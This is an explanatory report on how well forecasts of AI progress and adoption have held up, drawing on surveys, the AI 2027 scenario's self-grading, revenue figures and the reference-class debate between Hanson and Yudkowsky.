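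The report's staff grade their own predictions. They deliberately choose unlikely events, so a low hit rate doesn't prove poor judgment. A prediction that something will happen within a year counts as a hit whether it happens in the second month or the twelfth, so readers can tell from the grades when a forecast was too early but not when it was too cautious. Predictions of a quantity, such as a test score or a sum of money, can be found too high or too low.

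### A survey of 421 forecasters

In a survey that opened in late 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict a set of figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results. The 421 participants came mainly through the site's newsletter and social media. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They probably expected faster AI progress than almost any other group.

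The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median forecaster expected. A figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real bug reports | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
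| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

Only one of the five benchmark forecasts was too high, and two were too low by more than ten percentage points, so they show no tendency to predict progress too early. Some forecasters who explained their answers had expected labs to avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny.

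The forecasts' accuracy on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score from 2 to 24 percent while the survey was open, so people who answered late had much less of the increase left to predict.

The biggest surprise was revenue. Some forecasters may have confused annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, with the total for the year, which is much lower when sales are growing fast. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much, because the survey gave the starting figure in annualized form. But that figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

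The $16 billion forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times from the figure people were shown. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion. So in proportional terms, the old data account for roughly half of the shortfall, and the other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue actually grew 4.8 times.

Public concern, by contrast, rose only about a tenth as much as participants expected. Some had thought job losses would bring AI to the public's attention.

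Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, also overestimated public concern and greatly underestimated revenue, forecasting only about $17 billion. Unlike the median forecaster, she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark, as she reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In earlier years, she felt she had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated practical use, but she had not written down predictions that could confirm this.

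### Grading *AI 2027*

A single figure can't show whether a whole forecast is on schedule. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The project has graded the scenario twice by what it calls the pace of progress. A pace of 100 percent means that a figure is rising on the scenario's schedule. If a figure takes twelve months to reach the level the scenario gave for month nine, its pace is 75 percent, and its overrun ratio, which is the inverse, is 1.33.

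In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65 percent, a ratio of 1.5. They first averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power, and then combined the categories, which gave results between 58 and 66 percent. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central than what the models can do. The gap suggests that the build-up of computing power was closer to schedule than most other things.

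By August they put the pace at between 70 and 90 percent, with 75 percent as a working figure. That does not necessarily mean progress sped up, because they had changed the set of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and split one estimate of how much AI speeds up research into separate figures for public and internal models.

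The scenario's record varies a good deal by subject.

| Subject | Prediction | The authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents for everyday errands | Would struggle to win widespread use in 2025 | Correct |
| Coding agents | Would begin to transform programming | Correct |
| Speed-up of AI research | Would rise steadily from an early head start | Furthest behind schedule, partly because the head start was smaller than they had thought |
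| Lead of the top American lab | Three to nine months over its rivals | Too large, more like zero to two months |
| China | Would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 | Apparently has not happened |
| Chinese models | About six months behind | Roughly right, about four months on one index |
| Security at the top lab | Would withstand criminal hackers and insiders by mid-2026 | Not achieved |
| Public attention | Would rise sharply | The largest error among the measured predictions |

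The authors suspect that they chose a poor measure of public attention, since AI seems to them far more prominent than a year earlier, but answers to the polling question hardly changed. AI Digest's survey and Cotra relied on similar polling, so the three misses are not independent. The authors also graded their own forecasts, although they list their errors openly.

If the rest of the scenario slips as much as the start has, coding would be automated in mid-2027 at a pace of 75 percent, or in early 2028 at 60 percent. Correcting the remaining dates this way is a small reference-class forecast, with the forecasters' own earlier predictions as the class. It avoids having to find comparable technologies, but every case comes from the same scenario, and the hardest steps are still to come.

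### Longer in 2025, shorter in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also publish their current estimates, which have moved in both directions. The table gives their median dates for the arrival of an automated coder, which they define as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
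|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | March 2027 in the scenario | 2030, for a slightly harder milestone |
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Within roughly twelve months, Lifland's forecast date moved about two years later and then about a year and a half earlier. In August 2026 the group reported that its forecast dates had again moved slightly earlier.

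AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons for the spring shift. METR revised its time-horizon measurements, and new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code also reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its full release.

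One of the reasons was a judgment rather than a measurement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the requirement to one-year tasks. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

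In August the group added a method based on how many times faster AI makes a lab's software engineers, which it calls coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the method extrapolates the uplift minus one:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which would put the automated coder in spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the current uplift. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. An uplift of 4 would shorten the wait to about 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, which comes from METR's second trial with developers, would lengthen it to more than 44 months. Anthropic thinks its employees' estimate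 is somewhat too high, and METR thinks its own is too low.

Another method extrapolates the leading lab's revenue. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which struck him and made him slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs to all three himself, and the group concedes that it may have unknowingly leaned towards its existing views. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

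### Revenue in 2026

AI revenue beat the forecasts for 2025 but has fallen short of at least one for 2026. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted very fast progress and roughly projected annualized AI revenue of about $100 billion for 2026. The highest estimate in March was about $60 billion. Other reports that spring put annualized revenue at a little over $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic.

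The same revenue can therefore fall short of one forecast and exceed another. Someone who looked only at Aschenbrenner's figure would conclude that forecasts predict revenue too early, while someone who looked only at AI Digest's survey would conclude that they predict it too late.

Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. The forecast can't be scored until final figures are available after the month ends. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $45 billion, roughly 1.5 times the three labs' total in December 2025. If that growth took three months, continuing at the same rate through December 2026 would give about $145 billion. If it took four, the result would be just under $100 billion. Cotra's median lies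 between the two, but a few months of growth are a weak basis for predicting a whole year.

The labs' own expectations are harder to score because they often become public only afterwards. Amodei told his CFR audience that around 2019 he and his colleagues had expected AI models to earn billions of dollars within five years. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $6.4 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2024. But Amodei was recalling the prediction afterwards, "billions" is a loose threshold, and he had no reason to bring up predictions that failed. Anthropic's annualized revenue has since grown about tenfold a year. The AI Futures Project expects that growth to slow soon and currently estimates five to seven times a year.

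### Impressive models and useful ones

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AI to match humans at most work soon, but more useful at the slower rate predicted by people who expect that to take much longer. Epoch AI thinks AI Digest's survey largely supports this, except possibly on revenue.

The part about impressive models is less well supported than it seems. Participants who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 also predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest. If Patel were right, their predictions should have been clearly more accurate, but the two groups did about equally well. Those with longer timelines were slightly closer, though the difference was not statistically significant. Progress has also been slower than the short-timeline forecast *AI 2027* predicted, but time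 horizons in 2026 grew much faster than Cotra expected.

The remark is a good description of how useful agents were outside software in 2025. Agents that were supposed to book hotels and fill in forms did not work reliably, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it would be more accurate to call this the decade of the agent than the year of the agent. The remark fits software poorly, because agents' share of GitHub's pull requests rose from 17 to more than 40 percent in six months, and even people with short timelines underestimated what customers would pay.

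Revenue can beat forecasts while broad use, which surveys measure in people, firms or hours, lags. A few heavy users can add a great deal of revenue without changing the share of firms that use agents. In August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, consumed more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth consumed more than $7,000.

One person spending $600 a day for 250 working days would spend $150,000 a year. About 17,000 such people would produce Claude Code's February annualized revenue of $2.5 billion. At $200 a month, it would take about a million customers. Few customers spend as freely as a lab's own researchers, but the comparison shows that revenue is a poor guide to the number of users.

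Revenue can also rise before use becomes widespread, because a firm starts paying when it begins a trial, which may be years before most of its staff use the product every day. It keeps paying even if slow code reviews hold back the benefits. AI revenue also started from a very low level. The three labs' $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 equals about 0.1% of annual US GDP, so it could grow several times over while most workplaces hardly changed. Higher-than-expected revenue is therefore not enough reason to forecast that half of large firms will use agents sooner.

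## Surveys and usage data on AI agents at work

Revenue is a poor guide to how many firms use AI, so it helps to survey them directly. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. Firms report whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to be using it within six months. The second answer is a forecast that anyone can check after six months. Firms should also answer it fairly honestly, since they gain little by exaggerating their plans to the Census Bureau.

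### Plans for AI use and what happened

At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026).

*AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared firms' planned and actual use of AI from 2023 to 2026. AI use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent (TechInformed, 2026). The average error over the whole period was less than 2 percentage points, according to BEA's summary of the research, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. That error is larger than it sounds, because fewer than one firm in ten used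 AI for most of those years.

The forecast for 2026 comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI, and 22 percent expected to within six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) then gave a figure of 19.8 percent for the survey that closed on 3 May. The share of the planned increase that had arrived by then was:

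(19.8 − 18) / (22 − 18) = 45%

However, this was too early to judge the forecast. Firms had answered the winter survey between mid-November and early February, so their six months ended between mid-May and early August. The next table uses figures from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), which lists every wave of the survey. It dates each wave by the last day firms were asked about, so the Census Bureau's 3 May figure appears under 19 April.

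| Two weeks ending | Firms using AI | Share of planned increase that had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2026 | 19.8% | 45% |
| 3 May | 19.5% | 38% |
| 17 May, 31 May and 14 June | 20.6% each time | 65% |
| 28 June | 21.7% | 93% |
| 12 July | 21.5% | 88% |
| 26 July | 21.8% | 95% |
| 9 August | 22.4% | 110% |
| 23 August | 23.2% | 130% |
| 6 and 20 September | 23.8% each time | 145% |
| 4 October | 24.6% | 165% |
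| 18 October (reworded question) | 24.2% | 155% |
| 1 November (reworded question) | 25.0% | 175% |

Each wave goes to a different sixth of the sample and brings in about 20,000 answers, so random error alone is at least half a percentage point in either direction. Averaging six waves reduces that error. The six waves exactly half a year after the winter ones run from 17 May to 26 July and average 21.1 percent, so about 78 percent of the planned increase arrived on time. Because the Census Bureau rounded the 22 percent, that 78 percent could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent. Use passed 22 percent about seven and a half months after the middle of the winter survey instead of six, an overrun ratio of about 1.25.

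Highfill and Samuels reach a slightly more favorable conclusion by comparing an expectation of just over 20 percent in the last quarter of 2025 with actual use of just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The expected share moved between 20 and 23 percent from wave to wave, so whether firms look a little early or a little late depends on which waves are compared.

AI use grew more than firms had expected in the spring. In late April, firms expected at most 23 percent to be using AI by late October, a rise of about 3 points, but the actual rise was more than 4. For the 22 percent forecast, the winter dates fit better than the "Fall 2026" date on a poster by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), who also wrote the working paper. The poster dates the starting figure of 18 percent to April, when the survey already showed nearly 20 percent. If the fall date were right, AI use would have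 easily beaten the forecast.

Firms can evidently forecast their own use of AI six months ahead to within one or two percentage points, and they don't consistently predict adoption too early. But six months is a short time, and many of these firms had probably already chosen a product or approved a budget. Only about 10 percent of the firms contacted reply, and those that don't may have different plans.

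Respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey overestimated how soon AI would shrink their organisations' workforces. That year, 32 percent expected it to happen within a year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later 14 percent said it had. The 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern, so a change in who took part does not explain the gap. Among the new respondents, 39 percent expected cuts in the coming year.

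### Changed questions and weighted figures

The Census Bureau's figures for 2026 are not directly comparable with those for mid-2025 because the survey question changed. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services"; since then, it has asked about "any of its business functions". The reported share of firms using AI almost doubled between the last survey with the old wording and the first with the new. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no in September and yes in November without changing how it used AI. According to Allen, the share in manufacturing rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, while in professional services, where office work is the product, it rose by less than 50%.

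The question changed again in October 2026, when the Census Bureau, after an executive order, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and added the old name in brackets (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share dipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent in the first reworded wave and was 25.0 percent in the next. Any effect of the new name was too small to distinguish from the usual noise.

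The 18 percent figure for the winter gives every firm equal weight. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises it to 32 percent, which means that about a third of employees worked at firms that used AI, whether or not they used it themselves. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workers, and they use AI the most. Their rate in Willison's six-survey averages was about 30 percent in February 2026 and 40.7 percent in October. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the October rates ranged from 21 to 24 percent. AI will therefore probably reach firms employing half of all workers years before it reaches half of all firms.

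Other surveys give far higher figures. In November 2025, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives found that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks weighting and the mix of firms explain a considerable share of the gap with the Census Bureau's 18 percent. But weighting raises the Census figure only to 32 percent, which narrows the gap from 60 points to 46.

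A looser definition of use may explain much of the rest. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Executives may also feel pressure to say they use AI.

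The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) found that two-thirds of Texas firms used AI in May 2026, the same as in December 2025. The national Census figure rose by almost 3 points in that time, but the Texas survey had only 313 firms and could easily have missed a rise of that size.

### Agents in large firms

The Census Bureau does not count agents separately from chatbots or older kinds of AI. The main sources on agents are firms that sell something related to them. McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed people at all levels of organisations in 97 countries. For *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), Forrester, which sells research and advice to technology buyers, combined survey data with interviews of people who build agents. Sinch, which sells communications software, commissioned the survey in *The AI Production Paradox*.

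| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey) | 595 people at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 40% |
| Same survey | 1,035 people at smaller organisations | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 22% |
| Same survey | Organisations of all sizes | Scaling agents in one particular function | 3% to 12% |
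| Forrester | Leaders at large firms | "Adopting" agents | About 75% |
| Same research | Leaders at large firms | Agents in meaningful production, beyond chatbots | A small minority |
| Sinch | 2,527 leaders in customer communications | Agents in production in customer communications | 62% |

McKinsey's results range from 3 to 40 percent within one survey. An organisation counts toward the 40 percent if it is scaling agents in even one department. The percentages for the eleven functions add up to 84, so organisations are scaling agents in an average of 0.84 functions. Roughly 29 percent of all the organisations are scaling agents somewhere, so those organisations are doing so in about three of the eleven functions on average. McKinsey lists "scaling" as a phase after "experimenting" and "piloting", but each respondent decides what it means.

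Even a small change in a survey question affects the results. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations were scaling "software coding agents". But when McKinsey defined "AI agents" and asked about them in each function, only 10 to 12 percent said their organisations were scaling them in software engineering.

McKinsey's figure for large organisations rose from 27 percent in 2025 to 40 percent in 2026, while the figure for smaller ones stayed at 22 percent. The rise is well beyond what chance would produce in a sample of that size. The difference between the two groups is also real, because McKinsey asked both the same question.

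Sinch's 62 percent is harder to accept as a figure for large firms in general. It covers only customer communications, and in McKinsey's survey no function had more than 12 percent of organisations scaling agents. McKinsey included smaller organisations and required more than one working agent, but those differences probably don't explain the whole fivefold gap. Firms whose customer communications managers agree to answer a survey about AI in their field may well be ahead of other firms in using agents.

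The best-known result of the Sinch survey is that 74 percent of firms had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, CX Dive and *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) all reported it, but they relied on this one survey. If the 62 and 74 percent refer to the same group of firms, at least 36 percent have rolled back or shut down an agent and still have one running. Firms often roll back an agent to fix it rather than to abandon it.

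The 74 percent figure is a share of firms, and the share of agents that failed could be much lower. Suppose a firm launches six agents and each has an independent one-in-five chance of being shut down at some point. The chance that the firm shuts down at least one is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 percent. Firms with the most mature rules for managing AI had a higher rollback rate, at 81 percent. Sinch credits their better monitoring, but the reason may be that they run more agents.

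Sinch has a commercial interest in how readers interpret these findings. Its report includes the line "The problem isn't your AI. It's your comms infrastructure", and Sinch sells that infrastructure. About nine in ten of its respondents expected to have agents in production by the end of 2026, a forecast that can soon be checked.

### Cancelled projects and failed pilots

In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. People often cite this forecast, sometimes as if Gartner had counted cancelled projects, but it has another year to run. Gartner's accompanying poll asked 3,412 webinar attendees how much their organisations had invested in agents, not how many projects they had cancelled.

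Gartner's forecast of 40 percent would make agent projects about as likely to be canceled as other software projects. At the yearly cancellation rates of 13 to 29 percent already mentioned for ordinary software projects, between 29 and 57 percent of a group of projects would be canceled within two and a half years.

The claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders. They reported that 60 percent of organisations had looked into an AI tool built for a specific task, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into successful use.

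The 5 percent success rate is a share of all organisations, including those that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded, so the failure rate was 75 percent rather than 95. For general chatbots, 50 percent of all organisations had run a pilot and 40 percent had succeeded, so 20 percent of those that ran a pilot failed. Success meant a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool people used every day could still count as a failure. The sample was small, and Project NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, which gives it some interest in showing that existing tools fall short.

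McKinsey's respondents were slightly more positive. In 2026, 37 percent said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, although more organisations were scaling AI. Eight in ten said AI had made them personally more productive.

### Payments and traffic

Payment records show whether a firm paid for AI, which is less vague than words such as "scaling". Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks payments to AI companies by more than 85,000 American businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of them paid for an AI product in September 2026. The Census Bureau's figure for the same month was 23.8 percent.

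Ramp counts a firm as an adopter if it makes any payment for AI in the month, so a single $20 subscription qualifies even if nobody uses it. It misses free tools, AI built into other software and anything a firm pays for outside Ramp. Those gaps should make its figure too low, so the main reason it is more than twice the Census figure is probably that Ramp's customers are not typical businesses.

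The trends within Ramp's data are more useful than the overall level of adoption. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) finds that adoption differs much more by industry than by firm size, with software, publishing and finance at the top and restaurants and hotels at the bottom. The share of firms paying OpenAI levelled off late in 2025. Anthropic's share accelerated sharply in early 2026 and has overtaken it. Coding agents are a likely cause, since Claude Code was growing quickly at the time, but payment records do not show which product a firm bought.

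AI labs can see how people use their models, but each sees only its own customers. Anthropic's Economic Index found in September 2025 that computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 44 percent of the traffic from businesses that had connected Claude to their own software. In 77 percent of all this business traffic, the customer handed over a whole task instead of working through it with the model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), which drew on OpenAI's records, found that only 4.2 percent of messages from personal accounts were about programming. A forecaster who relied on one lab's records would get a distorted picture of where AI is used.

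### Coding agents

Coding agents have spread faster than any other kind. The table uses the full release of Claude Code as its starting point.

| Date | Event | Months from Claude Code's full release |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The start-up Cognition demonstrates Devin, an early coding agent | −14 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code | −3 |
| May 2025 | Full release of Claude Code | 0 |
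| March 2026 | Agents start 17% of pull requests on GitHub | 10 |
| May to June 2026 | 31% of large organisations are scaling coding agents | 12 to 13 |
| September 2026 | Agents start more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub | 16 |

If routine use means use by a third of large organisations, coding agents had nearly reached it about a year after Claude Code's release and a little over two years after Devin's demonstration. They had not reached half of large organisations by mid-2026. The GitHub figures are higher partly because they count changes rather than firms, and one keen user with several agents can submit many changes.

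Programmers adopted agents quickly partly because code is quick and easy to check. A programmer can run automatic tests on an agent's change within minutes and undo it if something breaks, whereas a company cannot undo an agent's disclosure of a customer's data. Checking code still takes time, and human review limited the gains in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied.

Software work is also in a form that an agent can use, because the code, bug reports and change history are all text, usually in one place. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, suggests that adoption depends on how far a firm has digitised its work and how much data it has. The Census Bureau's survey is consistent with this. Among firms that use AI, the most common uses are sales and marketing, business strategy and IT, and the least common are distribution, production and sourcing.

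Programmers can also build the tools they lack. An accountant who wants an agent to read the company's ledgers may have to wait for the IT department to connect it, but a programmer can write the connection in an afternoon. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had chosen not to buy at least one software product because they could build it themselves with coding agents. If that continues, coding agents may shorten the wait for AI in other departments.

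Coding agents may have spread quickly partly because the labs worked hard on them, not only because software is an easier place to deploy AI. A travel-booking agent as good as Claude Code might have spread quickly too. ChatGPT Agent's failure with a drop-down menu suggests that many other agents were not ready, at least in 2025.

Cost has become a limit on the use of agents, especially for organisations that have succeeded with AI. An agent that works for hours uses far more computing power than a chatbot that answers a question. McKinsey found that 18 percent of high performers had limited their use of coding agents because of cost, compared with 6 percent of other organisations. It defines high performers as organisations that attribute at least 5 percent of their operating profit to AI and consider the benefit significant.

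### What firms say is holding them back

Firms that don't plan to use AI most often say it does not apply to their work. In North Carolina, 63 percent of such firms gave this reason, according to the Independent Tribune. Some are surely right, since a roofing company has few tasks for an agent. Kent Applied's figures show a similar divide within health care, where nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. But a firm's answer also depends on what its owner knows about AI. About a fifth of the firms without plans told the Census Bureau that they lacked knowledge of what AI can do, and a similar share were concerned about safety.

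Larger firms that have already tried agents give other reasons:

- **Unclear returns.** Forrester finds that most companies cannot justify putting agents into production beyond narrow savings, so projects stay in the pilot phase.
- **Running costs.** One in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had limited their use of AI because of what it costs to operate.
- **Control and audit.** A firm has to record every action an agent takes and be able to defend it to an auditor, which Forrester considers too expensive at present. More than half of large firms report that agents are multiplying without proper oversight, even after adopting a standard American framework for managing AI risks.
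- **Security.** In Forrester's 2026 survey, 49 percent of people responsible for security named agents as a concern. Agents can impersonate one another or gain access they should not have.
- **Errors after launch.** CX Dive reports that nearly a third of the firms in Sinch's survey gave exposure of customer data as the leading cause of a rollback. Another 22 percent named false statements or damage to the brand, and 16 percent could not find out what had gone wrong.
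- **Scattered data.** Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, told CX Dive that agents need unified and well-organised data, which most organisations do not have.
- **Choice of supplier.** Forrester describes teams that put off a decision while they argue over whether to buy an agent, hire a contractor or build their own.
- **Unchanged working methods.** Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of other organisations.

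The last item, redesigning work, is the kind of delay that held back electric motors. But the comparison cannot show whether the redesign came before the benefits, because organisations may redesign their work when AI is already helping them. The survey also included only 92 high performers.

Better models would help with some of these delays more than others. A more reliable agent makes fewer false statements and needs less supervision, which also improves the return on investment, but it does not by itself clean up a firm's data or satisfy an auditor. Forrester argues that the technology has arrived and firms are not ready for it, but the rollbacks suggest that many of the agents were not ready either.

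These surveys show how common each obstacle is, but not how long it delays deployment. An audit requirement that nearly every firm mentions might take six weeks to meet, while a rarer problem, such as replacing an old records system, could take years.

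## Choosing the comparison class, with a worked forecast

To estimate a date, a forecaster needs past cases as well as knowledge of what holds firms back, and has to decide which cases count. A 60-year-old runner who smokes belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, runners and smokers, and each class has a different death rate. Every case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the statistics alone do not show which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

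An agent that reconciles company accounts likewise fits more than one comparison class. The firm that installs it is carrying out an IT project, and the typical public-sector IT project took 24 percent longer than planned. The agent may also be a general-purpose technology like the electric motor, which took 36 years to supply half of American factory power. And it is an AI agent, like the coding agents that nearly a third of large organisations were scaling about a year after Claude Code's full release.

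### The argument over outside views of AI

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued about this problem for years. They wanted to know when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would change the world, but much of their argument also applies to deployment.

In a 2005 mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky argued that an outside view needs past cases nearly as similar as repeated draws from one source. Kahneman's textbook team had such cases, because an expert could tell them how long other curriculum teams had taken. Yudkowsky thought there were no such cases for the arrival of AI, and that people who look for a reference class after forming an opinion will find one that supports it.

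Hanson had proposed a reference class even for unprecedented events. He suggested taking all past predictions of events that forecasters called unprecedented, then counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that nobody keeps a list of such predictions, so whoever compiled one would tend to recall the cases that suited their thesis. Hanson (2005) replied that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, much as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition.

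Later evidence partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. IT projects that their own staff called unique had large overruns, which supports Hanson. METR's first trial with developers supports Yudkowsky, because its result was the opposite of what the earlier coding experiments suggested.

Hanson's best-known outside view of AI, published in IEEE Spectrum as *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), uses past jumps in economic growth as the reference class. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so each jump multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months after another such jump, although Hanson's published estimate is a week to a month. He thought human-level machine intelligence was the most likely cause of such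 a jump.

The date of the next jump was less clear. The hunting economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008, so by comparison with those eras a jump would be overdue. But animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and that comparison puts the next jump at about 2075. Choosing a different earlier era moved the forecast by more than 60 years.

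Yudkowsky answered with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). In it, Plato argues that death is like sleep, so the dead must wake again, and he accuses anyone who mentions a difference of taking the inside view. His opponent asks why life should not be like a candle, which burns out and stays out. The opponent says that when people cannot agree on what a thing resembles, an outside view may not give a good estimate, and it may be better to reason cautiously about how the thing works, as the engineers of the first Moon landing did.

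Hanson replied in *Parsing The Parable* (2008) that uncertainty weakens inside views as well. Someone who models how AI will develop has to choose a few factors and guess their values, and people disagree about both. He also denied claiming that his reference class was the only one or the best.

Yudkowsky gave the problem a lasting name, "reference class tennis", in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Hanson compared self-improving AI with the start of farming and industry, and expected the whole economy to grow faster. A blogger called taw compared it with past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true, and expected nothing to happen. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, and would expect a change that makes cautious forecasts look absurd. These forecasts differ so much that, whatever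 happens, one of the three can claim afterwards that the outcome fit their class.

In the comments, Hanson objected to the suggestion that he was trying to end the discussion. He had engaged with many other arguments, and he saw inside and outside views as a continuum. He thought the important question was how well grounded a forecaster's categories are.

Robin Hanson's later forecasts show how much the comparison class matters. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he compared the current AI boom with earlier ones, saw no clear difference, and put human-level AI at least a century away. That comparison looks weak now that agents can complete software tasks that take a person a working week.

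Yudkowsky's objection is weaker for deployment than for the arrival of AI, because thousands of firms have already installed new software under similar budgets and with similar old systems in place. One more installation resembles those cases about as closely as one textbook resembles another. The objection is stronger for the spread of agents through a whole economy, which has few precedents, none of them involving a technology that could do part of the installation work.

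### Saying which method is in use

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, proposed dropping the disputed term "outside view". He listed the things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He also listed things people call an inside view, and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both lists.

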